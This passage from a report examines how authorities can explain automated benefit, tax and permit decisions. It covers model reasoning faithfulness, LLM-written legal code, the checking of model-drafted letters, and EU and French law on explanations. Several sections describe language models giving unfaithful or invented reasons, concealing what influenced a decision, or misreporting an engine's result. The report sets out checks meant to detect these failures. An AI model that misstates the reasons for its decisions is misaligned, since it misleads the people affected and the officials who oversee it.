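|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An authority that kept only the final answer would therefore lose much of the available evidence. The exact shares are less certain, because Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which a model might use for other reasons. Some models may also have reached the wrong answer without using the hint. Results can also depend heavily on the measuring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), overall faithfulness was 69.7 per cent according to one automated classifier and 82.6 per cent according to another.

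### Three ways to use a language model

These findings matter most when the model itself makes the decision. An authority can also use a model to write the rules that an engine runs, or to explain an engine's decisions. The table shows what people can check in each case.

| Arrangement | A citizen can check | An official can check |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides and writes the reasons | Whether the stated facts are true | Whether the reasons justify the result and, with many altered cases, whether something unstated influenced it |
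| The model turns the law into code and an engine decides | The recorded facts and the steps of the calculation | The code against the law, and its intermediate values against worked cases |
| An engine decides and the model words its trace | The facts and figures in the letter | Every statement in the letter against the trace |

### The model decides

An official can test whether a model's reasons would justify its decision without knowing how the model reached that decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) demonstrates such a test on a letter from CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. The letter said that a person living alone had lost the benefit because their gross income exceeded the limit.

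The software translates this sentence into a logical rule and retrieves the corresponding legal rule with its citation. It then adds the facts from the person's hearing record: $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41, against a limit of $2,082. A solver checks whether the rules and facts are consistent. Here they are, because the income is above the limit.

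This test would catch a letter that cited the wrong limit or a nonexistent rule, but it would not show whether the income was the actual reason for the refusal. If a model had refused the person because of their religion and then cited their income, the rule and the figures would still match.

### The model writes the code

Turning law into code by hand is expensive. Direct File, a tax filing system built by the US tax authority, cost 16 million dollars and took more than two years, according to Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*. Their October 2026 study had language models translate US tax forms and the official instructions into code. It treats each computed cell on a form as a separate function and works as follows:

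1. Software extracts the cells from the form and creates an empty function for each.
2. The model reads the instructions and fills in the functions.
3. The program runs on example tax returns for which the value of every cell is known.
4. If a cell has the wrong value, the model rewrites the function for that cell. The process repeats until every value matches.

For example, one cell calculates the deduction for state and local taxes. For 2025, most taxpayers can deduct up to 40,000 dollars, but the cap falls by 30 per cent of any income above 500,000, to a minimum of 10,000. Someone with an income of 550,000 dollars therefore has a cap of:

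40,000 − 0.3 × (550,000 − 500,000) = 25,000

If this person paid 30,000 dollars in state and local taxes, the correct deduction is 25,000. A program that ignored the reduction would put 30,000 in this cell. Comparing only the final tax would reveal an error, but comparing the cells would also show that it is in the deduction.

The researchers then froze the program and tested it on returns that accountants had written independently. The GPT-6 program calculated every return correctly, including all 51 for the 2024 tax year. When GPT-6 calculated 2025 returns without writing a program, it got 66 per cent right with web search and 38 per cent without it. The comparison is approximate because the published percentages imply that the two approaches were scored on different numbers of returns.

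Correcting individual cells was not always necessary or sufficient. GPT-6 also got every 2025 return right with ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the whole program after seeing its errors. Correcting individual cells raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on the 2025 returns from 17.5 to 95 per cent, but its accuracy on the 2024 returns reached only 35.3 per cent. Its main error was in the line that calculates refunds, which made every return with a refund wrong even though 91.4 per cent of all cells were correct.

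A perfect score on these returns does not prove that the program is correct. The examples used for repairs covered 94.6 per cent of the cells for 2024 but only 44 per cent of the branches, the alternative paths that a calculation can take. The test returns covered 73.1 per cent of the branches, leaving about a quarter untested, and an unusual household's return could use one of those untested branches.

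The researchers also used Claude Code to look for formal proofs that 50 cells programmed by Claude Opus 5.5 matched the reference program. Claude Code proved a match for 43 and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. Six of these differences came from errors by Opus. The seventh came from an error in the reference program, which used 400,000 dollars for certain widowed taxpayers where the instructions said 200,000. A model's code can therefore serve as a second implementation that helps people find errors in an existing system.

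Tax forms are easier to translate into code than statutes, because officials have already interpreted the law and broken it into small calculations. Benefits authorities may also lack example cases with a known value for every intermediate step. If they could create such cases, lawyers would have a practical way to review a model's encoding without reading all the code, though they would miss any misreading of the law that the examples shared.

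Once people have approved the code, the model does not need to be involved in individual cases. The engine can produce a trace whose steps determine the result, as it would with code written by a person.

### The model explains the engine's decision

A language model can be limited to translating between people and a rule-based engine. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype chatbot for a government guideline on Covid-19. The language model handles the conversation, while a rule-based controller runs a logical model of the guideline. LEXplain, a research project that works with Danish and Norwegian tax and social authorities, is investigating similar combinations in which a human keeps control of the decision.

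*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes how a language model and a decision engine could together answer a clerk who asks whether an invoice can be paid. The model sends the question to the engine and receives the decision, the decisive passages and a list of any missing evidence. The model then puts these into words, and another program checks that the reply uses the engine's word for the decision.

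That last check prevents the model from turning a refusal into an approval, but the rest of the reply could still be wrong. Suppose an engine refused the woman's request for tax remission because she was under pension age and her income of 1,610 euros was above the limit of 1,574. A model could misreport this in several ways, each of which needs a different check:

| Sentence in the draft letter | What is wrong | Check that would find it |
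|---|---|---|
| "We have approved your request." | The engine refused it | Compare the decision word |
| "Your income is 1,160 euros." | Two digits are swapped | Match every figure with the trace |
| "Your income and savings are too high." | The engine did not test her savings | Match every reason with a step |
| "Your income is too high." | She cannot see that the limit depends on her age | List the decisive steps and look for each one |
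| "You will qualify if your income falls by 30 euros." | An income of 1,580 is still too high | Run the rules again with the new income |

Software can easily do the first two checks if the trace stores decisions and figures in fixed fields. Matching reasons is harder, because a program has to interpret the letter and could misread it. One approach is the CalFresh method, which translates a written reason back into logic. An official could also compare the letter with the trace.

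Explanations written by language models need checking even when the rules are open to inspection. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which evaluates models' explanations of denied requests, reports that the explanations failed even though its rule systems were fully open to scrutiny. It also cites a benchmark in which evaluators recognised incomplete justifications at a rate close to chance. A reader who has only the letter explaining a decision may therefore not notice that a decisive step is missing.

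For routine letters, a fixed template is probably safer than a language model. *Hybrid AI Patterns* recommends templates where the audience and wording are known. A template for the woman's refusal letter could copy her age group, her income and the limit from the trace without ever swapping digits. A model is more useful if she replies with a question that nobody anticipated.

### The case for a "scrutable state"

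Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could make the US government more "scrutable", meaning easier for courts, legislators and the public to understand. Many people who lose a benefits case receive only a form letter that cites obscure criteria. A language model could cheaply write each of them an individual explanation. A disability claimant, for example, could learn that the medical evidence did not rule out sedentary work, which jobs an expert considered suitable, and what evidence an appeal would need.

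The same system could explain deadlines and procedural steps to people who cannot afford a lawyer. Caputo would let it give information but not recommend whether to appeal, but admits that the two are hard to separate. For someone with six weeks to object, even a list of the evidence that could change the decision would be valuable.

Caputo also sees several dangers. A model can invent a rationale or cite evidence that isn't in the file, so someone has to check the citations against the record and test the stated reasons on similar cases. An agency could slant its explanations to discourage appeals. Officials may approve a model's recommendations without thinking, which an agency could detect by monitoring how quickly they decide and how often they disagree with the model. For similar reasons, Caputo wants courts to ask whether the agency properly audited the system, rather than rely on the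 agency's account of why its AI reached a decision.

Caputo adds that human reasons have the same weakness. People often cannot say accurately what influenced their judgement, so an examiner who refuses a disability claim may sincerely give reasons that occurred to them only afterwards. Slosser and Olsen (2025) argue in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* that the law requires reasons that justify the institution's decision, whatever the official was thinking. On their view, a model that justified decisions as well as a person could meet the requirement. They are responding to the legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who argue that administrative law is concerned with the reasons the decision-maker actually considered.

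Slosser and Olsen's argument is strongest where the rules allow only one result. If an applicant's income is above a fixed limit, the refusal is correct whatever prompted it. The argument is weaker where the authority has discretion. A model could justify either approving or refusing the same loan, so the factor it leaves unstated decides who gets the money. An official might have the same bias, but a single model could apply it to every case in the country. However, researchers can test a model on thousands of altered applications and correct it for everyone, which is impossible with an individual official.

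### Showing the reasoning as a graph

Even a faithful explanation helps only if readers can find mistakes in it. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a diagram makes mistakes easier to find. Its prototype turns a model's rationale into a graph of premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion, with different lines for support and objections. Readers can open or close branches and see the full text behind each point.

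The researchers gave 204 people 15 puzzles each, either verbal or visual. Participants answered, saw a rationale as text or as a graph, and could then change their answer. Both formats contained the same reasoning, and five of the 15 rationales supported a wrong answer.

On verbal puzzles, people who saw graphs followed wrong rationales 14 percentage points less often than people who saw text, and corrected them 13 points more often. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. It also seemed concentrated among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Yet participants found the graphs less satisfying and more tiring than text.

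On visual puzzles the pattern reversed. People given graphs corrected errors 23 points less often but found the graphs more engaging and helpful. An authority that chose the format users said they preferred could therefore choose the one with which they correct fewer errors.

Legal reasoning is mostly verbal, so graphs might help an official follow a long argument about exceptions. But the puzzles contained all the information needed to solve them, while administrative files are often incomplete. A graph could not have supplied the job missing from the father's insurance records.

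Another approach is to also show readers an argument against the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and mathematics problems that they probably could not solve themselves. Their figures imply that participants accepted about 47 per cent of wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer, compared with 53 per cent when they saw only the answer and 55 per cent when they saw the model's reasoning. With 25 people in each group, these differences are uncertain. But the method would be easy to try. An official reviewing a model's draft refusal could also ask it for the best case for granting the application.

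## What EU law requires

If the father whose child benefit SVB refused does not want to rely on SVB choosing to explain its decision, he can look for a right to an explanation in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The GDPR is the most useful of these if SVB's software refused him without an official's involvement.

### Whether software decided alone

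Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, as Rijo notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The idea goes back to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when assessing someone's behaviour.

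Article 22 covers rule-based systems as well as learned models. It mentions profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability or economic situation, but only as one form of automated processing. The article does not require a decision to involve "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. That wording appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, and an authority might cite it to object that checking a child's age hardly involves such an evaluation.

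The word "solely" excludes more cases. Article 22 covers the child benefit decisions that SVB makes without an official, but normally not decisions made with the Amsterdam remission tool, because an official enters the facts and presses the button. However, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require the official's involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", according to Rijo. If an official refused every request with a red button without opening the file, the decisions would probably still be solely automated. The trace would look the same whether or not the official had opened the file, so an applicant could hardly prove from a single case that the official hadn't.

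In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, widened Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the agency would owe applicants no explanation, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

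Public authorities also divide work this way. Dutch municipalities, for example, decide on remission using advice from the Inlichtingenbureau's automated test. If a municipality followed negative advice almost every time, an applicant could argue that the advice was the real decision and that whoever is responsible for the test must explain it. The argument might fail, because SCHUFA's score estimated the probability of future behaviour, whereas the remission test applies fixed limits.

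Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions only when a contract requires them, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. A benefit is not a contract, and consent means little when someone needs the money, so authorities normally have to rely on legislation. The GDPR itself guarantees human review, a chance to give one's view and a way to contest the decision only when the decision is based on a contract or consent. When legislation authorises the decision, that legislation has to provide the safeguards.

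Automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information, must meet stricter conditions. The authority needs explicit consent or reasons of substantial public interest, and it must add safeguards. The date of conception on the French housing benefit form would probably fall under this rule if the family benefits fund used it in a fully automated decision.

### What the authority must disclose

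An authority that makes solely automated decisions must tell the people affected that it does so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the authority to do this without being asked. Article 13 covers data that the person supplied, for example on an application form, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as the population register. Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request, together with a copy of their personal data.

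The father needs to request information under Article 15 of the GDPR, because authorities usually provide the information required by Articles 13 and 14 when they collect the data, before they have decided anything. That earlier information can cover how SVB decides on child benefit in general, but not why it refused him.

An authority normally has one month to answer a request under Article 15, and it can take two more if the request is complex. If the father asked on the day he received the refusal and SVB answered after one month, he would have about two weeks of his six left to object. If SVB used the extension, the deadline would pass before he had the answer, but he could object first and ask for time to add his grounds.

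Under these articles, officials who decide with the help of software don't have to explain its logic unless their own involvement is only token. The person affected can still ask for a copy of their data. The woman who applied for remission could therefore obtain her recorded income, but not necessarily an explanation of how the software used it.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment (2025) gives the most detailed answer to what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her creditworthiness automatically and found it insufficient.

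The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it had already told CK enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

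That ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough. She challenged the refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed four items as a minimum, and a fifth that would let CK check the others. The Court of Justice did not adopt the list, but its judgment deals with most of the items:

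| Item on the expert's list | What it could tell CK | The Court's position |
|---|---|---|
| Her data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | Whether the agency had the right facts | She must be able to understand which data the agency used, and the general right of access lets her check them |
| The mathematical formula | How the agency combined the factors | A complex formula alone is not an explanation |
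| The value she received for each factor | Which factor lowered her score | No separate ruling |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | How close she was to a better value | It may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result |
| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Whether the agency had applied that rule to her | If the agency says the list contains other people's data or trade secrets, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what she can see |

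An invented example shows why the expert wanted more than the formula. Suppose the agency adds points for age to points for address and requires a total of 50. People aged 20 to 29 get 10 points for age, and those aged 30 to 39 get 30. A woman of 29 with 30 points for her address scores 40 and fails. She would learn almost nothing from the formula "age points + address points", but from the values and intervals she could work out that she would have scored 60 at the age of 30. She could learn the same thing without arithmetic from the sentence "you would have passed if you had been 30".

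CK also had reason to think the agency's information was false. The score it gave her showed very good credit standing, but she had been refused a contract for 10 euros a month because of its actual assessment. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the information was "contrary to the facts". It asked whether CK had a right to enough information to check the agency's answer, since otherwise any company could respond to a request with an invented explanation.

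The Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can effectively contest it, which supports giving the father an explanation before he has to object.

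On the question of false information, the Court said that CK could use her right of access to obtain the profile the agency had actually prepared for the operator. If that profile's result differed from the one she had received, the agency had to explain the difference. But the Court did not say that she must receive enough information to check the explanation herself.

In practice, the data protection authority or a court may have to do that checking. A company that wants to withhold information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data must show it to one of them, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The same reasoning should apply to a public authority that bought its software from a company. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied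 the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

### What this means for handing over a trace

An authority cannot meet its duty by sending the complete trace and nothing else. The Court rejected step-by-step descriptions that are too long or difficult to follow, and a trace for French housing benefit could run to a hundred lines. The mother's trace had only four lines, so four plain sentences would probably be acceptable, especially if the authority wrote "our records show that you live with a partner" instead of "exception does not apply".

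The authority still needs the trace to know which procedure it "actually applied". In this report's terms, the Court requires a faithful explanation. An explanation based on the Catala replica of French housing benefit would not meet this requirement if the payment system had calculated the amount differently. A letter containing plausible reasons generated by a language model would also fall short if something else had determined the result.

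The Court said that for profiling like that in CK's case, a national court could accept an explanation of how different data would have changed the result. An authority might therefore tell both women who applied for remission that their income was 36 euros too high. That might satisfy the duty to explain the logic, but the second woman would still need the copy of her data to find the mistyped income. It would therefore help anyone considering an objection to ask for both the explanation and the data.

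The judgment does not prevent an authority from attaching the trace to a short explanation. A lawyer or adviser could use the trace to find an error that the short explanation left out. The father might still not recognise that the software encodes the law wrongly. If the software required both residence and employment, a faithful explanation would mention both conditions, but the judgment does not require SVB to cite the article of the statute under which either is enough. The duty to name the legal basis comes from national law.

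### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act also applies when an official makes the decision. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right exists if:

- the authority based its decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one for critical infrastructure
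- the decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects
- the person considers that these effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights
- no other EU law already gives them this right

EU or national law can also make exceptions.

Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Child benefit would probably count. Ordinary tax assessments and building permits are not on the list. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act, gives tools that assess applications for public permits as an example of where bias can occur outside the high-risk category.

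### Whether a rule-based system is an AI system

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. It is difficult to say whether a rule-based system "infers" in this sense.

Recital 12 of the AI Act excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" from the definition of AI. But it counts logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw inferences from encoded knowledge, as AI techniques. An encoding of a statute seems to fit both descriptions.

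The European Commission tried to separate AI systems from other software in guidelines published in February 2025. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, in which software follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply knowledge encoded by experts to a patient's symptoms, do count as AI systems. MYCIN, one such system, would presumably have qualified. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

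By this standard, SVB's decision tree is probably not an AI system. eFLINT is harder to classify, because its reasoner derives new facts from encoded rules much as MYCIN did. A programmer could write the same child benefit rule as a decision tree or in eFLINT, with the same result for the father. His right to an explanation would then depend on the programmer's choice of tool, which is hard to justify.

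A system that uses no machine learning may still count as an AI system under the AI Act. The amended Act keeps a separate rule for high-risk AI systems developed without training a model, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and it leaves the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged. Encodings written by language models raise a further difficulty, because people have not "solely" defined the rules, even if lawyers approve the code afterwards.

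If courts treat ordinary rule-based software as outside the Act, EU law gives the most to people whose cases no official has touched:

| | Software decides alone | An official decides with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | Explanation of the logic under the GDPR | Copy of personal data only |
| Learned model | Explanation of the logic under the GDPR | Copy of personal data and, for benefits, an explanation under Article 86 once it takes effect |

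The remission tool belongs in the top right cell. Its trace would be among the easiest to turn into an explanation, but EU law may not require the municipality to provide one.

### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, with different dates for some parts. Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed several of these dates because, according to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, technical standards and national arrangements for assessing high-risk systems were late. For the systems in Annex III, it postponed the main rules on high-risk systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) to 2 December 2027.

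Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. The same is true of the transparency duties in Article 50, which the law firm COBALT warns companies not to overlook.

However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. An authority can argue that no system is legally high-risk before 2 December 2027, and that Article 86 therefore applies to none until then. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The authority's argument seems stronger, because Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, and until Article 6 applies, nobody can tell which systems are exempt.

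People may have to wait even longer for explanations from high-risk systems introduced before the new starting date. Under the amended Article 111, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Act applies to these systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a benefits authority introduced a learned model in November 2027 and left it unchanged, it could probably refuse until August 2030 to give the explanations that Article 86 requires.

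### The Charter's duty to give reasons

Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges "the administration to give reasons for its decisions", whether or not it used software to make them. This duty binds only the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, so it would help someone whose grant application the European Commission had rejected, but not someone dealing with SVB.

The Court of Justice confirmed this limit in 2014 in *YS and Others*, a Dutch case about residence permits. The applicants wanted to see an internal document in which an official had set out the legal reasoning behind the decisions. The Court held that they could not use Article 41 to obtain it from a national authority. Under the data protection directive that preceded the GDPR, they could obtain the personal data in the document but not the legal analysis.

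The Court also treats good administration as a general principle of EU law, which can bind national authorities when they apply EU law. This could matter to the father because he has recently returned from abroad. If SVB had to use the EU's rules on coordinating social security to decide which country should pay, he could argue that the principle required SVB to give reasons. In a purely Dutch case, he would rely on Dutch law instead.

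### The proposal to amend the GDPR

Regulation 2026/1744 began as one of two simplification proposals that the Commission published on 19 November 2025, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The other, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws, is still under negotiation.

The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a permission with conditions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critical analysis from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the current article as a general ban with exceptions. The difference matters because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a ban narrowly. The Commission also wanted to clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make the decision.

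The Council, which represents the member states' governments, moved away from the first of these changes early on. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of changes to the structure of Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise preserved "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) kept the clarification about contracts and the Commission's statement that companies should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

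The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus (document ST 14756/26) on 21 October 2026, as Rijo reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The position probably leaves the structure of Article 22 of the GDPR intact, since White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, lists changes on pseudonymised data, sensitive data and AI training, but none to Article 22. The clarification about contracts would in any case make little difference to decisions on benefits, taxes and permits, because authorities base these on legislation.

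Changes to access requests could affect citizens more. The Commission wanted to treat access requests as abusive when people make them for purposes other than protecting their data. An authority could have used that rule against someone who requested data to prepare an objection. The May draft from the Council of the EU instead requires the authority to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as deliberately burdening public authorities. The father has no such intention, but an authority might be tempted to allege one if thousands of claimants sent similar requests after a scandal like the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The draft also excludes public authorities from a proposed relaxation of Article 13, so they would still have to inform people when collecting their data.

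The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo. *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026) reports that a joint draft by two committees in June largely kept earlier safeguards on automated decision-making. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that Parliament should agree its position in February. It can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that. Until that text takes effect, the father can rely on the current Articles 13 to 15 and 22.

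## What national laws require

An official decided the case of the woman who applied for tax remission, so EU law may give her only a copy of her data, but national administrative law can give her more. France, the Netherlands, Germany, Finland and Spain all require an authority to give reasons when it refuses someone a benefit, whether or not it used software, though Germany allows exceptions. All five also have statutes or judgments that deal specifically with software. The countries differ in whether a person has to ask for the information, whether the rules cover decisions an official makes with the software's help, and what happens when an authority ignores the rules.

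### The French right to an explanation

France has the most detailed rules. Article L311-3-1 of its Code on Relations between the Public and the Administration, which parliament added in 2016, applies when an authority bases a decision about a particular person or organisation on "algorithmic processing". The authority must say explicitly in the decision that it used such processing. If the recipient asks, it must also provide the rules that define the processing and the main features of how it applied them. Lanna (2026), in *France*, lists both duties as in force.

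Article R311-3-1-2 specifies what the authority must supply on request. It lists four items, which the authority has to present in an intelligible form and can withhold only to protect a legal secret. If the mother with the invented child allowance lived in France, she could learn the following:

| What the authority must supply | What the mother could learn |
|---|---|
| How far, and in what way, the processing contributed to the decision | Software calculated the whole amount |
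| The data it processed and their sources | Two children and a partner, both from a form she filled in two years ago |
| The parameters it applied to her situation, and any weighting | A rate of 100 euros per child |
| The operations it performed | It tested Articles 4 and 3, applied Article 2 and multiplied 2 by 100 |

This is close to a full trace in readable form. She could find the mistake in the second row because she knows her partner has moved out. The fourth row should show that the mistake cost her money, since testing Article 3 is an operation. But an authority might argue that an exception was not part of the calculation if it did not apply.

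The list does not include the legal basis for each step. She would have to find that in the ordinary statement of reasons. In France, that statement must cover both the legal and the factual considerations, according to Olsen and colleagues in *What's in the Box?* (2021).

The French rules cover far more decisions than the EU's. Etalab's *Expliquer les algorithmes publics* (2023), a guide from the government's open data department, counts even a paper scoring grid as an algorithm. It also confirms that the duties apply to decision support as well as fully automated decisions. A French applicant for tax remission could therefore ask how the software had contributed, even if an official issued the decision. She would not need to show that eFLINT is an AI system or that the authority had processed personal data. Companies and associations have the same right.

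Some algorithms are exempt because disclosure would reveal a protected secret. Etalab gives the example of a system that selects taxpayers for fraud checks.

Two further duties help people who want to check the encoding, not just one decision. Authorities with more than 50 full-time staff must publish the rules of the main algorithms on which they base individual decisions, except for local authorities with 3,500 inhabitants or fewer. Anyone can also request the source code of an authority's software, because it counts as an administrative document.

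### When France allows software to decide alone

In 2018 the French parliament widened the range of decisions that an authority can leave entirely to software. Opponents of the law argued that authorities would give up their power to assess individual situations. They also feared that if algorithms rewrote their own rules, an authority would not be able to tell which rules it had applied.

France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), upheld the law because it set three conditions:

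- **Disclosure:** the decision must carry the notice, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it cannot let the algorithm decide alone.
- **Review:** the person must be able to ask the administration to reconsider, and whoever does so cannot rely on the algorithm alone.
- **No sensitive data:** the algorithm must not process information about matters such as health, religion or ethnic origin.

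The court added that the authority must understand the processing well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it was applied to them. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval therefore cannot be the only basis for a decision.

The review condition prevents a rule-based system from simply confirming its own decision. Other countries have similar safeguards. Finland forbids automated reviews with very few exceptions, according to *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025). In Hungary, an authority must issue an automated decision within 24 hours, and the recipient has five days to ask for a full procedure instead.

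The ban on sensitive data is stricter than the GDPR's, which allows exceptions. If the date of conception on the housing benefit form counts as health data, the family benefits fund cannot use it in a fully automated decision, even if it explains the calculation well.

French authorities must disclose the parameters and weightings they applied, even if an official took the decision. With a learned model, they may be able to estimate each factor's weight only approximately. In *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), the Défenseur des droits, the French institution that defends users of public services, therefore questions whether authorities can lawfully use such models even for decision support. It asks the government to determine which ones they can use. Rule-based systems do not have this difficulty, because their parameters are figures such as an income limit.

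### What happens when French claimants ask

*Vous voulez savoir quel calcul a motivé une décision de la CAF* is a guide by the campaign group Changer de Cap to asking how a local family benefits office (CAF) calculated a sum. It suggests using this right when a payment is lower than expected, or when the office demands money back and explains only that it has "recalculated" the person's entitlement. The guide treats each monthly payment as a new decision, so a claimant can ask about a changed amount even if no letter came with it.

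The guide includes a model letter that quotes both articles and all four items, which is sensible because the Défenseur des droits found that officials have trouble recognising requests that do not cite the code. Changer de Cap also advises people to ask even if their decision has no notice about an algorithm, since authorities rarely include one.

If the office does not reply within a month, this counts as a refusal under *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (Journal officiel, 2017). The claimant then has two months to go to CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents. CADA can only give an opinion, so the claimant may still need a court order to get the information. People in France generally have two months to challenge a benefits decision. Someone who asks for an explanation on the first day and gets an answer after a month still has a month left, but someone who gets no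 reply will probably have to challenge the decision without the explanation.

*L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) reports on 14 requests that researchers at the university in Créteil made to test how well such requests work. The requests concerned algorithms used by public and private bodies, and relied on the French code, data protection law or both. Six led to an answer on the substance. Only one of those was positive, from the public employment agency, which handed over the source code of a program that prioritises jobseekers' emails. Fourteen requests are too few to estimate a success rate, and the algorithms were very different, ranging from metro turnstiles to tax fraud detection. But the result fits the Défenseur des droits' finding that the duty to publish the rules of the main algorithms has largely not been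 followed.

Ducros and colleagues also collected 163 court rulings on article L311-3-1 from June 2022 to August 2024. All but two concerned social benefits, usually demands for repayment. Only one court annulled a decision because the notice was missing. In 90 per cent of the cases the claimant had the same lawyer, who had a background in technology law. Most people who could have used the argument therefore probably did not know about it.

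The claimants suspected that a risk score had selected them for a check. The courts mostly replied that an official had carried out the check and then demanded the money, so the algorithm was not the basis of the decision. In five cases, the court faulted the claimant for not proving that an algorithm had played a part, although the notice that should have told them was missing. In another 37 rulings, the courts treated the notice as a formality that does not affect whether a decision is lawful.

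These rulings offer little guidance on a claimant who asks how software calculated a benefit, because the calculation is much more clearly the basis of the decision than a score that triggered a check. They do show that the right is a weak way to overturn a decision, partly because of how parliament wrote the penalty. In 2018 the government proposed that a decision without the notice should be void. It acknowledged in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018) that article L311-3-1 also covers decisions that rest only partly on an algorithm, but it put the penalty in an article of the data protection law that deals with fully automated decisions. According to Ducros and colleagues, the Senate had wanted the penalty to apply to partly automated decisions as well. The penalty took effect in July 2020. There is no penalty for failing to publish an algorithm's rules.

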